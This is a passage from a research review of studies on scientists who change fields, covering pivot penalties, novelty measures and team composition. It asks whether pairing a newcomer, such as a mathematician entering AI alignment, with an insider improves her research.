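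Other results suggest the opposite. Hill and colleagues compared researchers only with themselves, and included only those who had published exactly five papers in the previous three years. The penalty was largest for people in the first three years of their careers and smallest for those with ten or more, though these differences could easily be due to chance. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* found that a researcher's papers had about 26% more impact in periods when she was one standard deviation more specialized. This reward shrank with experience but never disappeared. Overall, the evidence gives little reason to think that older researchers are especially bad at changing direction.

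Some scientists who change field were already successful. In more than 80% of fields, researchers who wrote about COVID-19 were older on average than those who didn't, and their earlier work had had more impact. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that highly productive scientists switch topics less than others in the first 12 years of their careers and more than others afterwards. This may be because young researchers often switch when a topic isn't working out, while established ones are freer to follow their interests. If so, a senior recruit is likely to be a better researcher than the typical switcher, and the raw gap of 5.2 points would exaggerate her disadvantage.

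### When the whole field moves

Researchers who stay with their old methods sometimes suffer for it too. In 2012 a breakthrough by AlexNet, a neural network that recognizes images, turned machine learning towards deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in the decade before this change, tracking their papers at the same conferences until 2022.

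Bao and colleagues scored, from 0 to 100, how similar the text of a researcher's papers each year was to that of her earlier ones. They measured impact by where her papers ranked in citations among all papers from the same conference and year. After the change, a researcher whose work was 10 points less similar to her past work ranked about 1.8 percentiles higher for impact but published about 0.28 fewer papers a year. The gain in impact was close to zero until 2015 and then grew. Bao and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the gain to the popularity of the topics that researchers moved to.

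This looks like the opposite of the pivot penalty, but the gain is modest and the loss of output is substantial. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the researchers who stayed closest to their earlier work scored highest. They also matched 926 pairs of researchers with similar earlier records, one of whom then stayed closer to her old work than the other. Those who stayed closer published 0.84 more papers a year, and their impact was only one percentile lower, a difference that could easily be chance. This comparison covers a decade of each person's work, so it is the more relevant one for a funder making a long appointment.

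These researchers did not change discipline either. Someone who took up neural networks in 2014 already knew the conferences and much of the mathematics, and many of her colleagues were learning the same things then. In this report's terms, she was an insider throughout, so the study is weak evidence about what would happen to a geometer.

It is more useful as a warning about insiders, because the most prolific researchers changed direction least. A funder who chose a newcomer's partner in 2013 by the length of their publication list could have picked an expert in methods that the field was about to abandon. Alignment researchers study systems that change quickly, so their experience could go out of date in the same way.

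### After a star's death

Insiders can also affect who enters a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened to areas of biomedical research when a leading figure died. The title alludes to the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. From a pool of 12,935 elite life scientists, Azoulay and colleagues identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

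Azoulay and colleagues took each paper on which one of these stars was the last author (in biology, usually the head of the laboratory) in the five years before death, and used an algorithm to find the articles closest to it in content. The algorithm ignores who cites or works with whom. They treated each set of articles as a subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. These subfields are narrow, with about 76 articles on average by the year of the death. For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by living stars of similar age. These papers had appeared in the same journals and years as the deceased stars' papers and had similar numbers of citations.

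After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In a 2015 working paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated the increase at 8.6%, which in such small subfields is probably less than one extra article a year. But the extra articles drew on different literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues were surprised that these articles came mostly from newcomers rather than from the star's rivals within the subfield.

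They doubt that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1% of the stars who died sat on a panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States. Instead, they think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure, because most of the new entry occurred where the star had been especially accomplished. The star's collaborators could still keep outsiders away after the star's death. Fewer outsiders entered when these collaborators had influence over funding or publication, and fewer also seemed to enter close-knit subfields.

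These outsiders had not moved far, which may help explain why they did well when large pivots usually do badly. A subfield of 76 articles is so narrow that an outsider could be a biologist from the same building, and Azoulay and colleagues could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or had funding from the National Institutes of Health. People who enter a subfield after a death have also chosen when to move, and may have had a good idea in mind for years, whereas the pivot penalty is an average over everyone who moves, for whatever reason.

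The study doesn't compare outsiders who had a partner with outsiders who had none, but its results suggest that an insider's eminence can be a drawback in a partner. An eminent insider could introduce a newcomer to the field's important people, but she might also be the person whose views the newcomer would otherwise have challenged. A funder who wants new approaches might do better with a competent insider who has less of a reputation to protect.

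### After the first paper

A funder who recruits a mathematician hopes for more than one paper. But the measure Hill and colleagues use goes back only three years, so someone who changes field and stays there soon stops counting as a switcher. Suppose a geometer writes two papers a year, each with 30 references, all to one geometry journal, then moves to alignment and from that day cites only one machine-learning journal.

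| When she writes the paper | Geometry references in previous three years | Machine-learning references in previous three years | Pivot size |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 180 | 0 | 1.00 |
| After one year | 120 | 60 | 0.55 |
| After two years | 60 | 120 | 0.11 |
| After three years | 0 | 180 | 0.00 |

If a scientist moves to a new field and stays there, a hit paper in her fourth year counts in the data as a success for someone who never changed field. For scientists like her, the pivot penalty mainly reflects the first few papers after the move, and it would be much the same whether these scientists recovered after two years or never recovered.

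Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with everything its author had written before, and still found a penalty. On that measure, a geometer with 30 years of papers would score about 0.9 even after three years in alignment. But this comparison groups her first attempt with her later papers, so it can't show whether she improved. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher whose pivot fails should give up or keep building expertise in the new field.

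A fair test of whether switchers recover by themselves would follow everyone from the day they moved, including those who gave up and returned to their old field, and compare them with similar researchers who never changed field. Those who gave up may have published one weak paper or none in the new field, so a study that left them out might mostly include people for whom the move had gone well. If switchers recover by themselves within two years, help is worth most at the start, and a funder can soon give the insider's time to someone else. If they don't, the funder may have to pay for the partnership for as long as the switcher stays.

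## Publication records of unusual knowledge combinations

Someone who changes field usually brings sources that the new field rarely cites. Whether these help may depend on the paper's other content, of which its reference list is a rough record. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They found that the papers most likely to become hits combined sources mostly in very ordinary ways but included a few unusual combinations. This seems to favour pairing, since an insider could supply the ordinary combinations and a switcher the unusual ones.

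### Scoring a reference list

Uzzi and colleagues listed every pair of works in each paper's references and replaced each work with the journal it came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers from the same year. With 15,613 journals in the database, there were about 122 million possible pairs.

Two large journals will often appear together by chance, so the researchers also needed to estimate how often to expect this. They used a computer to shuffle the citations between papers. Each paper still cited as many works and received as many citations as before, with the same spread over time, but which paper cited which was random. *Co-citations in context* (2019) reports that they did this ten times. Suppose two journals appear together 40 times, while the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 12. The pair's score is the actual count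 minus the average, divided by the standard deviation: z = (40 − 100)/12 = −5, so the pair is unusual. If they had appeared together 400 times, z would be 25. In the real data for 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

Uzzi and colleagues call a paper highly novel if the 10th percentile of its scores is below zero, and highly conventional if its median score is in the upper half of all papers' medians. Most papers contain mostly ordinary combinations. In the 1990s, half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and fewer than 3% had a median below zero. Yet about 41% of papers counted as highly novel.

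A paper needs very few unusual references to pass the test for novelty. Suppose a paper has 30 references, which form 435 pairs, and that pairs from the same field always score above zero while pairs from different fields always score below it.

| Geometry references | Machine-learning references | Pairs from different fields | Highly novel? | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | 29 (7%) | No | Above zero |
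| 2 | 28 | 56 (13%) | Yes | Above zero |
| 5 | 25 | 125 (29%) | Yes | Above zero |
| 15 | 15 | 225 (52%) | Yes | Below zero |

Two geometry references are enough to make an otherwise ordinary machine-learning paper highly novel, while an even mixture of geometry and machine-learning references makes it unconventional. Real journal pairs fit this pattern less consistently, since only 40.1% of pairs from different disciplines scored below zero in the 1990s.

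*Co-citations in context* criticizes the shuffling for ignoring disciplines, so that a chemist's reference can change places with a sociologist's. Compared with these shuffled references, almost any two chemistry journals will seem to belong together, so the median score may mostly reflect whether a paper stays within one discipline. *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018) points to a problem with journals that cover all of science. *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* accounted for 9.4% of the unusual pairs, even though a biologist who cites a biology paper in *Nature* is not doing anything unusual.

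### Conventional papers with something unusual

Uzzi and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% of the whole dataset for citations in its first eight years. The table shows the hit rates for papers published from 1990 to 2000.

| | Low novelty | High novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Low conventionality | 2.05% | 5.33% |
| High conventionality | 5.82% | 9.11% |

Papers with both qualities were almost twice as likely to be hits as the average paper. The same pattern appeared in other decades and when the researchers took account of field. But only 6.7% of papers had both qualities, so these papers accounted for about one in eight hits.

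In Uzzi and colleagues' figures, the hits associated with novelty and conventionality simply add up, although they emphasize the mixture. High novelty goes with about 3.3 more hits per hundred papers whether or not the papers are conventional, and high conventionality goes with about 3.8 more whether or not they are novel. If a switcher's ideas needed an insider's knowledge to succeed, one would expect novelty to go with a larger increase in hits among conventional papers, but the figures give no sign of this.

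Teams were more likely than single authors to write highly novel papers. The rate was 36.1% for one author, 39.8% for two and 49.7% for three or more. Compared with single authors, teams of three or more were 37.7% more likely to include unusual combinations, while pairs were only about 10% more likely. Teams and single authors were equally conventional. These figures provide little evidence about pairing in particular, because they don't separate a geometer working with an alignment researcher from two geometers working together.

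### What switchers' papers lack

Hill and colleagues applied the same two scores in their study of the pivot penalty. Papers with large pivots, in which researchers moved a long way from their earlier work, were more often highly novel than papers with the smallest pivots (49% to 58%, compared with 31%) but less often highly conventional (27% to 30%, compared with 79%).

An insider could plausibly fill this gap, because she knows which results her colleagues take for granted and could connect the mathematician's idea to them. Uzzi and colleagues give the example of Darwin, who began *On the Origin of Species* with familiar facts about the breeding of domestic animals. An alignment researcher might help the mathematician find an equally familiar starting point.

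A rough estimate suggests that unusual references account for only about a quarter of the pivot penalty. If the hit rates in the table above applied to the papers Hill and colleagues studied, those with large pivots would lose about 1.9 percentage points by being less conventional and gain 0.6 to 0.9 by being more novel. The net loss would be 1.0 to 1.4 points, whereas the actual gap in hit rates between the smallest and largest pivots is 5.2 points. The estimate is rough because the two studies cover different years and define hits differently.

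Hill and colleagues' own test is even stronger evidence against this explanation. Among 379,346 papers from 2010 that were in the middle half for conventionality, they found that a full pivot lowered the chance of a hit by 10.1 percentage points. After they adjusted for the remaining differences in novelty and conventionality, the figure was still 9.8 points, and conventionality itself no longer made a detectable difference. The test excludes the least conventional papers, which include many large pivots, but the penalty should have shrunk much more if a lack of ordinary references were the main problem.

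A conventional reference list also doesn't show that an insider helped. The score compares a paper with science as a whole, so a paper with 25 geometry references and five from machine learning scores the same as one with the numbers reversed, at least in the simplified example above. The mathematician could therefore take all the conventional references from her old field. Authors can also add references to please reviewers. Shi and Evans found that scientists cite sources similar to their publishing journal nearly 500% more intensively than distant ones, and suspect that this is partly to win favour. An insider could spend an afternoon telling the mathematician which papers to cite without improving the research.

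An expert in the new field could also help a researcher who is moving into it by vouching for her, without doing any research with her. In *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, the penalty for applying to a PhD programme in a new discipline was about three-quarters smaller when one of the applicant's referees published in that discipline, though the evidence is only suggestive.

### Expeditions into distant fields

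Shi and Evans provide the main evidence against the idea that researchers do worse when they go far from their own field. They found that expeditions, in which researchers publish for a distant audience, predicted hits (papers in the top 10%) better than unusual careers or unusual teams did. Biomedical papers from the most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits, which implies a hit rate of about 35%. Papers from such expeditions did well even when the authors' careers and teams were not unusual, so a mixed team doesn't seem to be necessary. The association was even stronger in physics.

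The expedition score depends on a statistical map of journals and conferences. Shi and Evans give each venue i a list of numbers, θᵢ, which add up to 1 and describe how far it belongs to each of several underlying fields. They then list every venue where any of a paper's authors has published, counting each venue once. If the new paper appears in venue v, its score is

expedition novelty = average over the listed venues of (1 − θᵢ · θᵥ)

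Suppose there are only two underlying fields. A geometry journal has the values (0.9, 0.1) and a machine-learning journal has (0.1, 0.9). A geometer who has published only in the geometry journal and now publishes in the machine-learning journal scores 1 − (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.82. An insider who has published only in the machine-learning journal and publishes there again scores 1 − (0.01 + 0.81) = 0.18.

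Shi and Evans also found that papers with surprising content or surprising sources did well. Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of cited journals were about four times as likely as random papers to be hits, and nearly half of those that also had the most surprising content were hits. Papers that had won Nobel prizes had unusually surprising content but cited less surprising combinations of journals than average. Shi and Evans think that prize committees undervalue work that crosses disciplines. Citation counts may instead overstate its value, since a tool that many fields use can collect thousands of citations without being a great discovery. Experts who recommended biomedical papers on a reviewing website were especially likely to label those with surprising sources as technical advances, interesting hypotheses or controversial.

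### Why large pivots fail and expeditions succeed

The largest pivots have a hit rate of 2.2%, while the most surprising expeditions have one of about 35%. The difference between a top 5% and a top 10% threshold doesn't explain this gap, because Hill and colleagues find a severe penalty at both.

Their adjustment for field may matter more, since Shi and Evans don't describe making one. Suppose that 20% of papers in molecular biology are hits by Shi and Evans's definition, but only 4% of papers in nursing. A nursing researcher who publishes an average molecular biology paper then has five times her usual chance of a hit. Moves in the opposite direction would offset this, so the difference between fields helps explain the result only if researchers tend to move towards heavily cited fields.

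The difference in period probably explains less. Shi and Evans looked at the impact of papers published up to 2000, while Hill and colleagues' data run to 2015. The pivot penalty has grown since 1970, so it should be smaller in the older papers, but a smaller penalty is still far from a large advantage.

Both studies measure the impact of published work only, and Shi and Evans suggest that the success of surprising papers depends on the scepticism they face in peer review. If journals accept only the best expeditions, a hit rate of 35% says little about a mathematician who is about to attempt one. The selection would have to be severe to account for the whole advantage, though. Suppose that all ordinary papers were published and 10% of them became hits. Expeditions would have the same overall success rate only if about 71% of them were never published. Among the preprints that Hill and colleagues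 followed, only about a third of those with the largest pivots failed to appear within five years. (Some expeditions presumably never get as far as a preprint.)

Shi and Evans also don't compare expeditions with the same researchers' other papers. Eminent scientists may have more chances to publish outside their field, and their papers might have been hits in any field. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the pivot penalty shrank by a quarter to a half, depending on which papers they included. There is no equivalent figure for expeditions. Shi and Evans call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause success.

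The expedition score has two features that could inflate the result. One is that authors can score highly just by publishing in a general journal. If the map has ten underlying fields and a journal covers them all equally, with a value of 0.1 for each, every author who publishes there scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, including someone who has never published anywhere else. General journals such as *Nature* and *Science* are very highly cited, so some of the apparent success of expeditions may be the success of papers in general journals. Comparing papers within the same journal would help to settle this. Hill and colleagues did so for pivots, and most of the penalty remained.

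The score also counts venues where a researcher published long ago. Suppose a geometer publishes in ten geometry journals and then spends 20 years publishing at a single machine-learning conference. Ten of her eleven venues are far from machine learning, so she still seems to be on an expedition in her twentieth year at the conference. Her pivot size, which goes back only three years, could have fallen to zero long before. Shi and Evans's successful travellers may therefore include many people who changed field years ago and stayed because it went well.

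Even without these problems, the two studies measure different things. Pivot size compares a paper's sources with those the author used before, while the expedition score compares the paper's audience with the author's earlier audiences. If the mathematician presents a paper at a machine-learning conference but mostly cites her usual geometry sources, she makes a small pivot and a long expedition. If she writes about neural networks for her usual geometry journal and cites only machine learning, she makes a large pivot but hardly any expedition.

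This suggests that both results could be right. Researchers may do well when they take what they already know to people who don't know it, and badly when they start again with an unfamiliar literature. Uzzi and colleagues' results fit this, since a paper that rests mostly on geometry and adds a few references to machine learning can be both conventional and novel. If so, the mathematician should look for an alignment problem where her geometry is useful, rather than retrain as an ordinary alignment researcher. An insider could help her find such a problem and explain her solution to people who have never studied geometry. But this is a guess until someone scores the same papers on both measures and checks whether long expeditions with small pivots are the ones that succeed.

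The patent results are a reason for caution. Expeditions did not significantly predict hit patents, but large pivots still did worse than small ones. Shi and Evans argue that inventors cross technical boundaries so often that doing so is no longer a useful signal. If they are right, the advantage of expeditions could depend on how sharply a field is separated from others. Alignment already draws on several disciplines, so a paper by an outsider may be less surprising there than in biomedicine.

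### Team size and variety

Uzzi and colleagues count authors without knowing each author's field. Lee, Walsh and Wang (2014), in *Creativity in scientific teams*, asked scientists at American universities and hospitals about the projects behind particular papers. Their main sample contains 1,493 papers from 2001 to 2006, each with at least two authors. The scientists reported the fields of up to seven authors, choosing from a list of 29 fields.

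To measure variety, Lee and colleagues squared each field's share of the team, added the squares and subtracted the total from 1. A team of one geometer and one alignment researcher would score 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest possible score for two people. A team of three alignment researchers and one geometer would score 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375. The average score was 0.23, and more than half of the teams came from a single field.

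Lee and colleagues scored novelty much as Uzzi and colleagues did, but divided the actual number of journal pairs by the expected number instead of subtracting it. Novelty increased with team size up to about seven authors and then fell. Teams with a greater variety of fields wrote more novel papers, and so did teams that divided up the work more. Once Lee and colleagues accounted for this variety, team size no longer predicted novelty. Larger teams seem to have been more novel because their members were more varied. This result is better evidence for mixing fields than the 37.7% figure.

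Lee and colleagues found different results for impact, which they measured by whether a paper was among the top 1% in its field and year. Novel papers were more likely to reach the top 1%, and larger teams had a further advantage even when their papers were equally novel. This advantage kept growing beyond seven authors, where novelty was already falling. But variety of fields made no detectable difference once novelty was taken into account. A funder who adds a geometer to a team of alignment researchers might therefore expect more unusual papers, and perhaps more high-impact papers as a result, but no additional impact from the mix of fields itself.

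Lee and colleagues think large teams do well partly because each author has colleagues who notice and cite the paper. They also mention that team members can check each other's work before publication. The survey can't separate these two effects, which matters for pairing because an insider who catches the mathematician's mistakes improves the research, while citations from the insider's colleagues only make it look better.

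It is also hard to tell whether mixed teams produce novel ideas or people with novel ideas recruit mixed teams. A mathematician who already has an unusual idea about alignment may look for a partner because of it. Lee and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by repeating their novelty analysis without the projects that had gone largely as planned, since a team is less likely to have been chosen for a result that nobody expected. Variety still predicted novelty, which is reassuring, but a project can change a lot and still keep the idea that brought the team together.

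The survey also doesn't identify field switchers, so it counts long-standing partners from two fields the same as a newcomer paired with an insider. Because Lee and colleagues left out single-author papers, their results can't show whether the mathematician would write more novel papers with an alignment researcher than alone.

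## Comparisons of switchers with and without an insider

Few researchers have compared people who enter a new field with and without an expert's help. Arts and Fleming (2018), in *Paradise of Novelty—Or Loss of Human Capital?*, come closest. They studied US inventors from 1975 to 2002 and found that inventors who explored a new field produced more novel but less valuable work. The loss of value was smaller when inventors worked with experts in the field, and also when they used its scientific literature, which costs a funder much less than a partner does.

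### Inventors who enter a new field

Arts and Fleming measured novelty by new combinations and value by citations. They compared each inventor's work in new fields with the same inventor's other work at the same firm, so lasting differences between inventors or between firms can't explain the results.

Suppose an inventor's patents collect ten citations each in her own field, seven when she enters a new field alone, and nine when she enters it with an expert. Working with the expert reduces her loss from three citations per patent to one. But the expert's own patents would collect ten each, so if the two worked separately in the new field, one patent from each would collect seventeen citations in total. They would exceed that together only if they finished two joint patents in the time the two separate ones would take. The average number of citations per patent doesn't show whether they would.

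Experts also choose whom to work with. If five newcomers approach the same expert, she will probably join the one with the best idea, so joint patents could be worth more even if the experts contributed nothing. Comparing an inventor only with herself doesn't solve this problem, because the same person can have a good idea one year and a bad one the next.

Arts and Fleming had a natural experiment for the effect of entering a new field, but not for the effect of working with an expert. Michigan used to ban noncompete agreements, contracts that stop employees from leaving to join a competitor. In 1985 the state's legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident. An inventor who wanted to change jobs might then have had to change field as well. Arts and Fleming used the repeal as an outside influence on whether inventors explored new fields, and the results agreed with their main comparison.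 This is good evidence that entering a new field raises novelty and lowers value. But the inventors pushed into new fields by the repeal still found experts, or failed to, in the usual ways, so the result about collaboration remains a correlation.

As with the retractions, even the result about entering a field may overstate what a volunteer would lose. Noncompete agreements also weaken employees' bargaining position, which could harm their work in other ways.

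The finding about scientific literature helps explain what the experts contribute. Experts and reading both reduce the loss, which suggests that newcomers lack knowledge and that some of it is in print. If experts mainly supplied contacts or a respected name, there would be little reason for reading to help as well. But inventors may use scientific literature mostly on projects where the science is already good, and such projects might be more valuable anyway. The expert may also be the person who tells the newcomer what to read.

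It would be useful for the funder to compare newcomers who have read the literature and have an expert partner with newcomers who have only read the literature. If reading provides most of the benefit, the mathematician could spend three months with the main alignment papers before taking up anyone's time, and would then need the insider only for what the papers didn't cover.

### Staff scientists at large facilities

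Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, provide some evidence that a partner who makes a newcomer's work more valuable does not also make it more ordinary. They analysed 273,109 papers from 76 large research facilities, such as synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays for studying materials and molecules. Outside scientists apply for time at these facilities, and staff scientists help them. The outsiders bring the research question, and the staff know what the machine can do, including things nobody has written down. This resembles a pairing, although a chemist who uses a synchrotron for the first time has not changed field.

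Zhang and colleagues counted a paper as novel if its reference list included enough unusual pairs of journals. After they adjusted for differences such as field, year and team size, the predicted share of novel papers was 35.8% for teams without a staff scientist among the authors, 35.9% for teams with staff authors in a supporting role, and 37.9% for teams led jointly by staff and outsiders. When the researchers instead matched similar teams, co-led teams had a share 1.8 percentage points higher than teams without staff, compared with about 2.1 points in the adjusted estimates. Matching showed no clear difference for teams with staff in a supporting role.

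These figures don't separate teams that had staff help from teams that had none, because staff also assist many teams without becoming authors. Outsiders typically offer authorship when a staff scientist has contributed something substantial, so an unusual project might lead to coauthorship rather than result from it.

The researchers also had to infer who led each paper. They trained a model on published statements of what each author had done, then used it to predict roles from clues such as author order and career length. The model was reasonably accurate, but its many mistakes probably make the difference between leading and supporting look smaller than it is.

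The measure of novelty is a more serious problem. As the example of geometry and machine-learning references showed, two unusual references in a list of 30 can make a paper count as novel. A staff scientist who helps write a biology paper may add a couple of references to journals about X-ray instruments, and a co-leader has more say over the references than someone in a supporting role. The paper could then pass the test without containing a new idea. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the number of references, but this doesn't remove the problem.

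#### Newcomers and experienced users

Newcomers gained more from working with staff than experienced users did. Zhang and colleagues divided teams by whether any of the outsiders leading the work had previously published with the facility's staff. Where none had, teams with a supporting staff scientist were about 22% more likely to write a novel paper than teams with no staff author, and teams with a staff co-leader were about 18% more likely. Where at least one had, a supporting staff scientist made no clear difference, and teams with a staff co-leader were only about 4% more likely to write a novel paper.

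The regression behind these figures also compares newcomers with experienced users. The table gives the odds of a novel paper implied by the regression's coefficients, with the odds for newcomers who have no staff author set at 1.

| Leaders' history with the staff | No staff author | Staff in support | Staff as co-leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never published together | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.35 |
| Published together before | 1.43 | 1.39 | 1.53 |

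Newcomers with a supporting staff scientist have the same odds of producing a novel paper as experienced users with no staff author. We would expect this if newcomers learn from the staff the first time and remember what they learned. If the benefit came from dividing knowledge between specialists, it should have lasted longer. If the learning explanation is right, an insider's time is best used on a newcomer's first project, and a funder could then assign the insider to someone else. However, scientists who have published with staff before may also differ from newcomers in other ways that make their papers more novel, such as having more ambitious projects.

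The advantage of having a staff author also varied by field. Teams with a staff author were 4% more likely to write a novel paper in the physical sciences, 7% more likely in the life sciences and 16% more likely in the health sciences. Medical researchers are probably the users who know least about how an X-ray source works, so this fits the idea that an insider matters more to researchers who are further from their own field.

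#### How much of the team should be insiders?

In Zhang and colleagues' main analysis, novelty was highest when staff made up about 46% of the authors and held about 30% of the leading roles. Teams in which staff held more than about 60% of the leading roles did worse than teams in which staff only supported the work. Zhang and colleagues suggest that too many staff draw a project into the facility's routines. This resembles the worry that an insider will steer a newcomer towards the field's standard problems.

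The figure of 46%, which seems to favour an equal partnership, is not robust. Facilities differ in how novel their users' papers are and in how many staff they have. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the facility, the evidence for a best share of staff in the team disappeared. They write that all their hypotheses held up under this check, but this one didn't. The advantage of staff co-leadership did hold up, though the evidence for it was weaker.

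All of these results concern novelty rather than value, so they are of limited use to the funder. Switchers already produce unusual work, but Arts and Fleming found that the value of their work falls, and a partner who makes their papers even more novel might not help with that.

### A recommender in the new field

The evidence that an insider can help a switcher by vouching for her comes from 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one American university. The researchers scored the distance between each applicant's previous degree and the programme from 0 to 1 by comparing the language of abstracts from the two fields. Among applicants who changed field, the average distance was 0.305.

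For applicants without a recommender in the programme's field, each unit of distance lowered the chance of admission by 3.5 percentage points. For those with one, it lowered the chance by 0.9 points, which is 74% less. At the average distance, the reduction was about 1.1 points without such a recommender and 0.3 points with one, compared with an overall admission rate of about 15%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant on this measure of distance, but it was significant on both of the other measures tested, one based on how often applicants move between two fields and the other on whether the fields differed.

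A recommender in the programme's field also raised the chance of admission for applicants who weren't changing field, by 1.1 percentage points. If both effects are real, an applicant who moves an average distance and has a recommender in the new field is slightly more likely to be admitted than one who stays in her field and has no recommender there.

But some of these recommenders may not be insiders. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* sorts recommenders into 27 broad areas, one of which covers both physics and astronomy. A physics graduate who applies to study astronomy therefore counts as changing field, and her old physics professor counts as a recommender from the new field. Such moves are common. If they carry a smaller penalty than moves of the same measured distance between broad areas, recommenders from the new field would seem to help even if their letters made no difference.

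The result also concerns what admissions committees believe, not how good the research is. A letter may reassure a committee because it shows that the applicant has already taken courses or done research in the field, and that experience could matter more than the letter. The equivalent for the mathematician might be to have an alignment researcher tell a funder or hiring committee that she is serious. This would take an afternoon, so the result is weak support for a three-year partnership.

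The students' later outcomes are arguably more relevant to pairing, because doctoral students usually have a supervisor in their new field. The average student who had changed field was 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time than a student who had not. But the researchers found no clear difference in how many papers the two groups published or how often others cited them. Students who had moved further were also not clearly more or less likely to be among the top 20% of their cohort for citations. Established scientists who move far from their earlier work do much worse than this.

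Factors other than supervision could also explain the students' results. Admissions committees had already turned away the applicants they thought weakest, and a new graduate has less specialized knowledge to leave behind than a geometer with 30 years of papers. The publication data are also rough, because the researchers could not find an author record for 28% of the students and assumed that those students had published nothing.

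### Large teams and new co-authors

Hill and colleagues' results seem to count against pairing. They divided papers from 2020 by team size and, separately, by number of new collaborators, again judging each paper by its journal. The pivot penalty persisted even in larger teams and among people with more new collaborators, where one might expect it to disappear if working with others protected switchers.

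However, the two results are compatible, because Arts and Fleming found that experts reduced the loss of value from entering a new field, not that they removed it.

The new collaborators in Hill and colleagues' study also needn't be insiders. Hill and colleagues count a co-author as new if the author has never published with them. They recorded whether new collaborators came from the author's field or a different one, but not whether they came from the field the paper was about. If the mathematician writes about alignment with a chemist she has never published with, the chemist counts as a new collaborator from a different field but knows no more about alignment than she does. If she writes a second paper with the same alignment researcher, he no longer counts as new, although he is still an insider.

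#### What the average hides

Another problem is that Hill and colleagues average pivot size across a paper's authors, which makes it hard for an insider to appear in the group with the largest pivots, at least in a small team. Pivot size can't exceed 1, so if a team of n people has an average of m, no member can have a pivot size below n × m − (n − 1). The table shows this minimum for an average of 0.9.

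| Authors | Smallest possible pivot size of any author |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0 |

Researchers who stay within a broad field average about 0.5. So if a two-author paper has an average of 0.9, both authors have moved much further than an insider usually would. Papers like this, with no insider among the authors, have a poor record.

When a switcher and an insider write a paper together, their average pivot size is usually in the middle of the range, where the insider's help is hard to see. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the chance of a hit falls in a straight line from 8% at a pivot size of 0 to 2% at a pivot size of 1. A switcher at 0.9 who works alone has a 2.6% chance. She then writes a paper with an insider at 0.1, whose help raises the chance to 5%. The paper's average pivot size is 0.5, where the line also gives 5%. Anyone who plots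 hits against average pivot size will conclude that insiders make no difference to the penalty, even though this one nearly doubled the switcher's chance.

Hill and colleagues also ran analyses that use each author's own pivot size, so a joint paper appears once as a large pivot for the switcher and once as a small one for the insider. This avoids the averaging, but it still mixes switchers who had an insider with those who didn't. Their data would allow a better test, which would compare papers on which the same researcher moved equally far from her own earlier work, with and without a co-author who had already worked close to the paper's topic. Her general ability couldn't explain a difference between these papers, though her choice of partner still could.

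*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (Alnor, 2026) adds up team members' experience instead of averaging their distance, using nearly a million biomedical papers. It distinguishes a team's experience in a topic, meaning how much its members have worked on it, from its specialization, meaning the share of their work that was on it. If an insider has written 20 papers on a topic and a newcomer has written 60 on other things, together they have as much experience in the topic as the insider alone, but their specialization is only 25%.

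Both measures predicted whether a paper would be among the most cited 5%, but experience was a much stronger predictor. This is mildly encouraging for pairing. If total experience is what matters, a newcomer who joins an insider gains all of the insider's experience, and the insider loses little by working with someone whose record is in another field. But a total doesn't distinguish one veteran with 30 papers from three people with ten each, so the result can't show whether a single insider is enough. It also can't show that the newcomer contributes anything.

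### Teams of generalists

In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) question whether specialists from different fields should be paired. They studied 49 million papers by three million scientists and classified each scientist as a generalist or a specialist. Papers by all-generalist teams were more likely to be highly disruptive than papers by mixed teams or teams of specialists. Later authors tend to cite a disruptive paper without citing the work it built on, as if it had replaced that work.

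The classification depends on how fast a scientist adds new fields as she publishes more papers. Lin and colleagues model the number of fields, F, as growing with the number of papers, N, roughly as

F = N^β

Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, has a β of 0.72. With that β, someone with 100 papers would have worked in about 28 fields. A physicist in Lin and colleagues' example has a β of 0.23, which gives about three fields for the same number of papers. They call anyone with a β above the median a generalist.

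On this measure, a senior mathematician who moves to alignment is probably still a specialist. If she has written 100 papers in two fields and alignment is her third, her β is about 0.24. An alignment researcher who has never worked on anything else is also a specialist, so the two would count as a team of specialists, not a mixed team, even though they come from different fields. A mixed team in this study could also be two physicists, one of whom has moved between fields more.

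The study is relevant to choosing whom to pair, although it doesn't test pairing itself. A recruit who has already changed field several times may cope better with another move than one who has spent her career on a single subject. Lin and colleagues found that generalists are less attached to the literature they learned at the start of their careers, and that they remain more likely than specialists to write disruptive papers as they get older. Generalists also publish less. Since β describes a whole career, some people may count as generalists partly because their early moves went well and encouraged them to keep moving.

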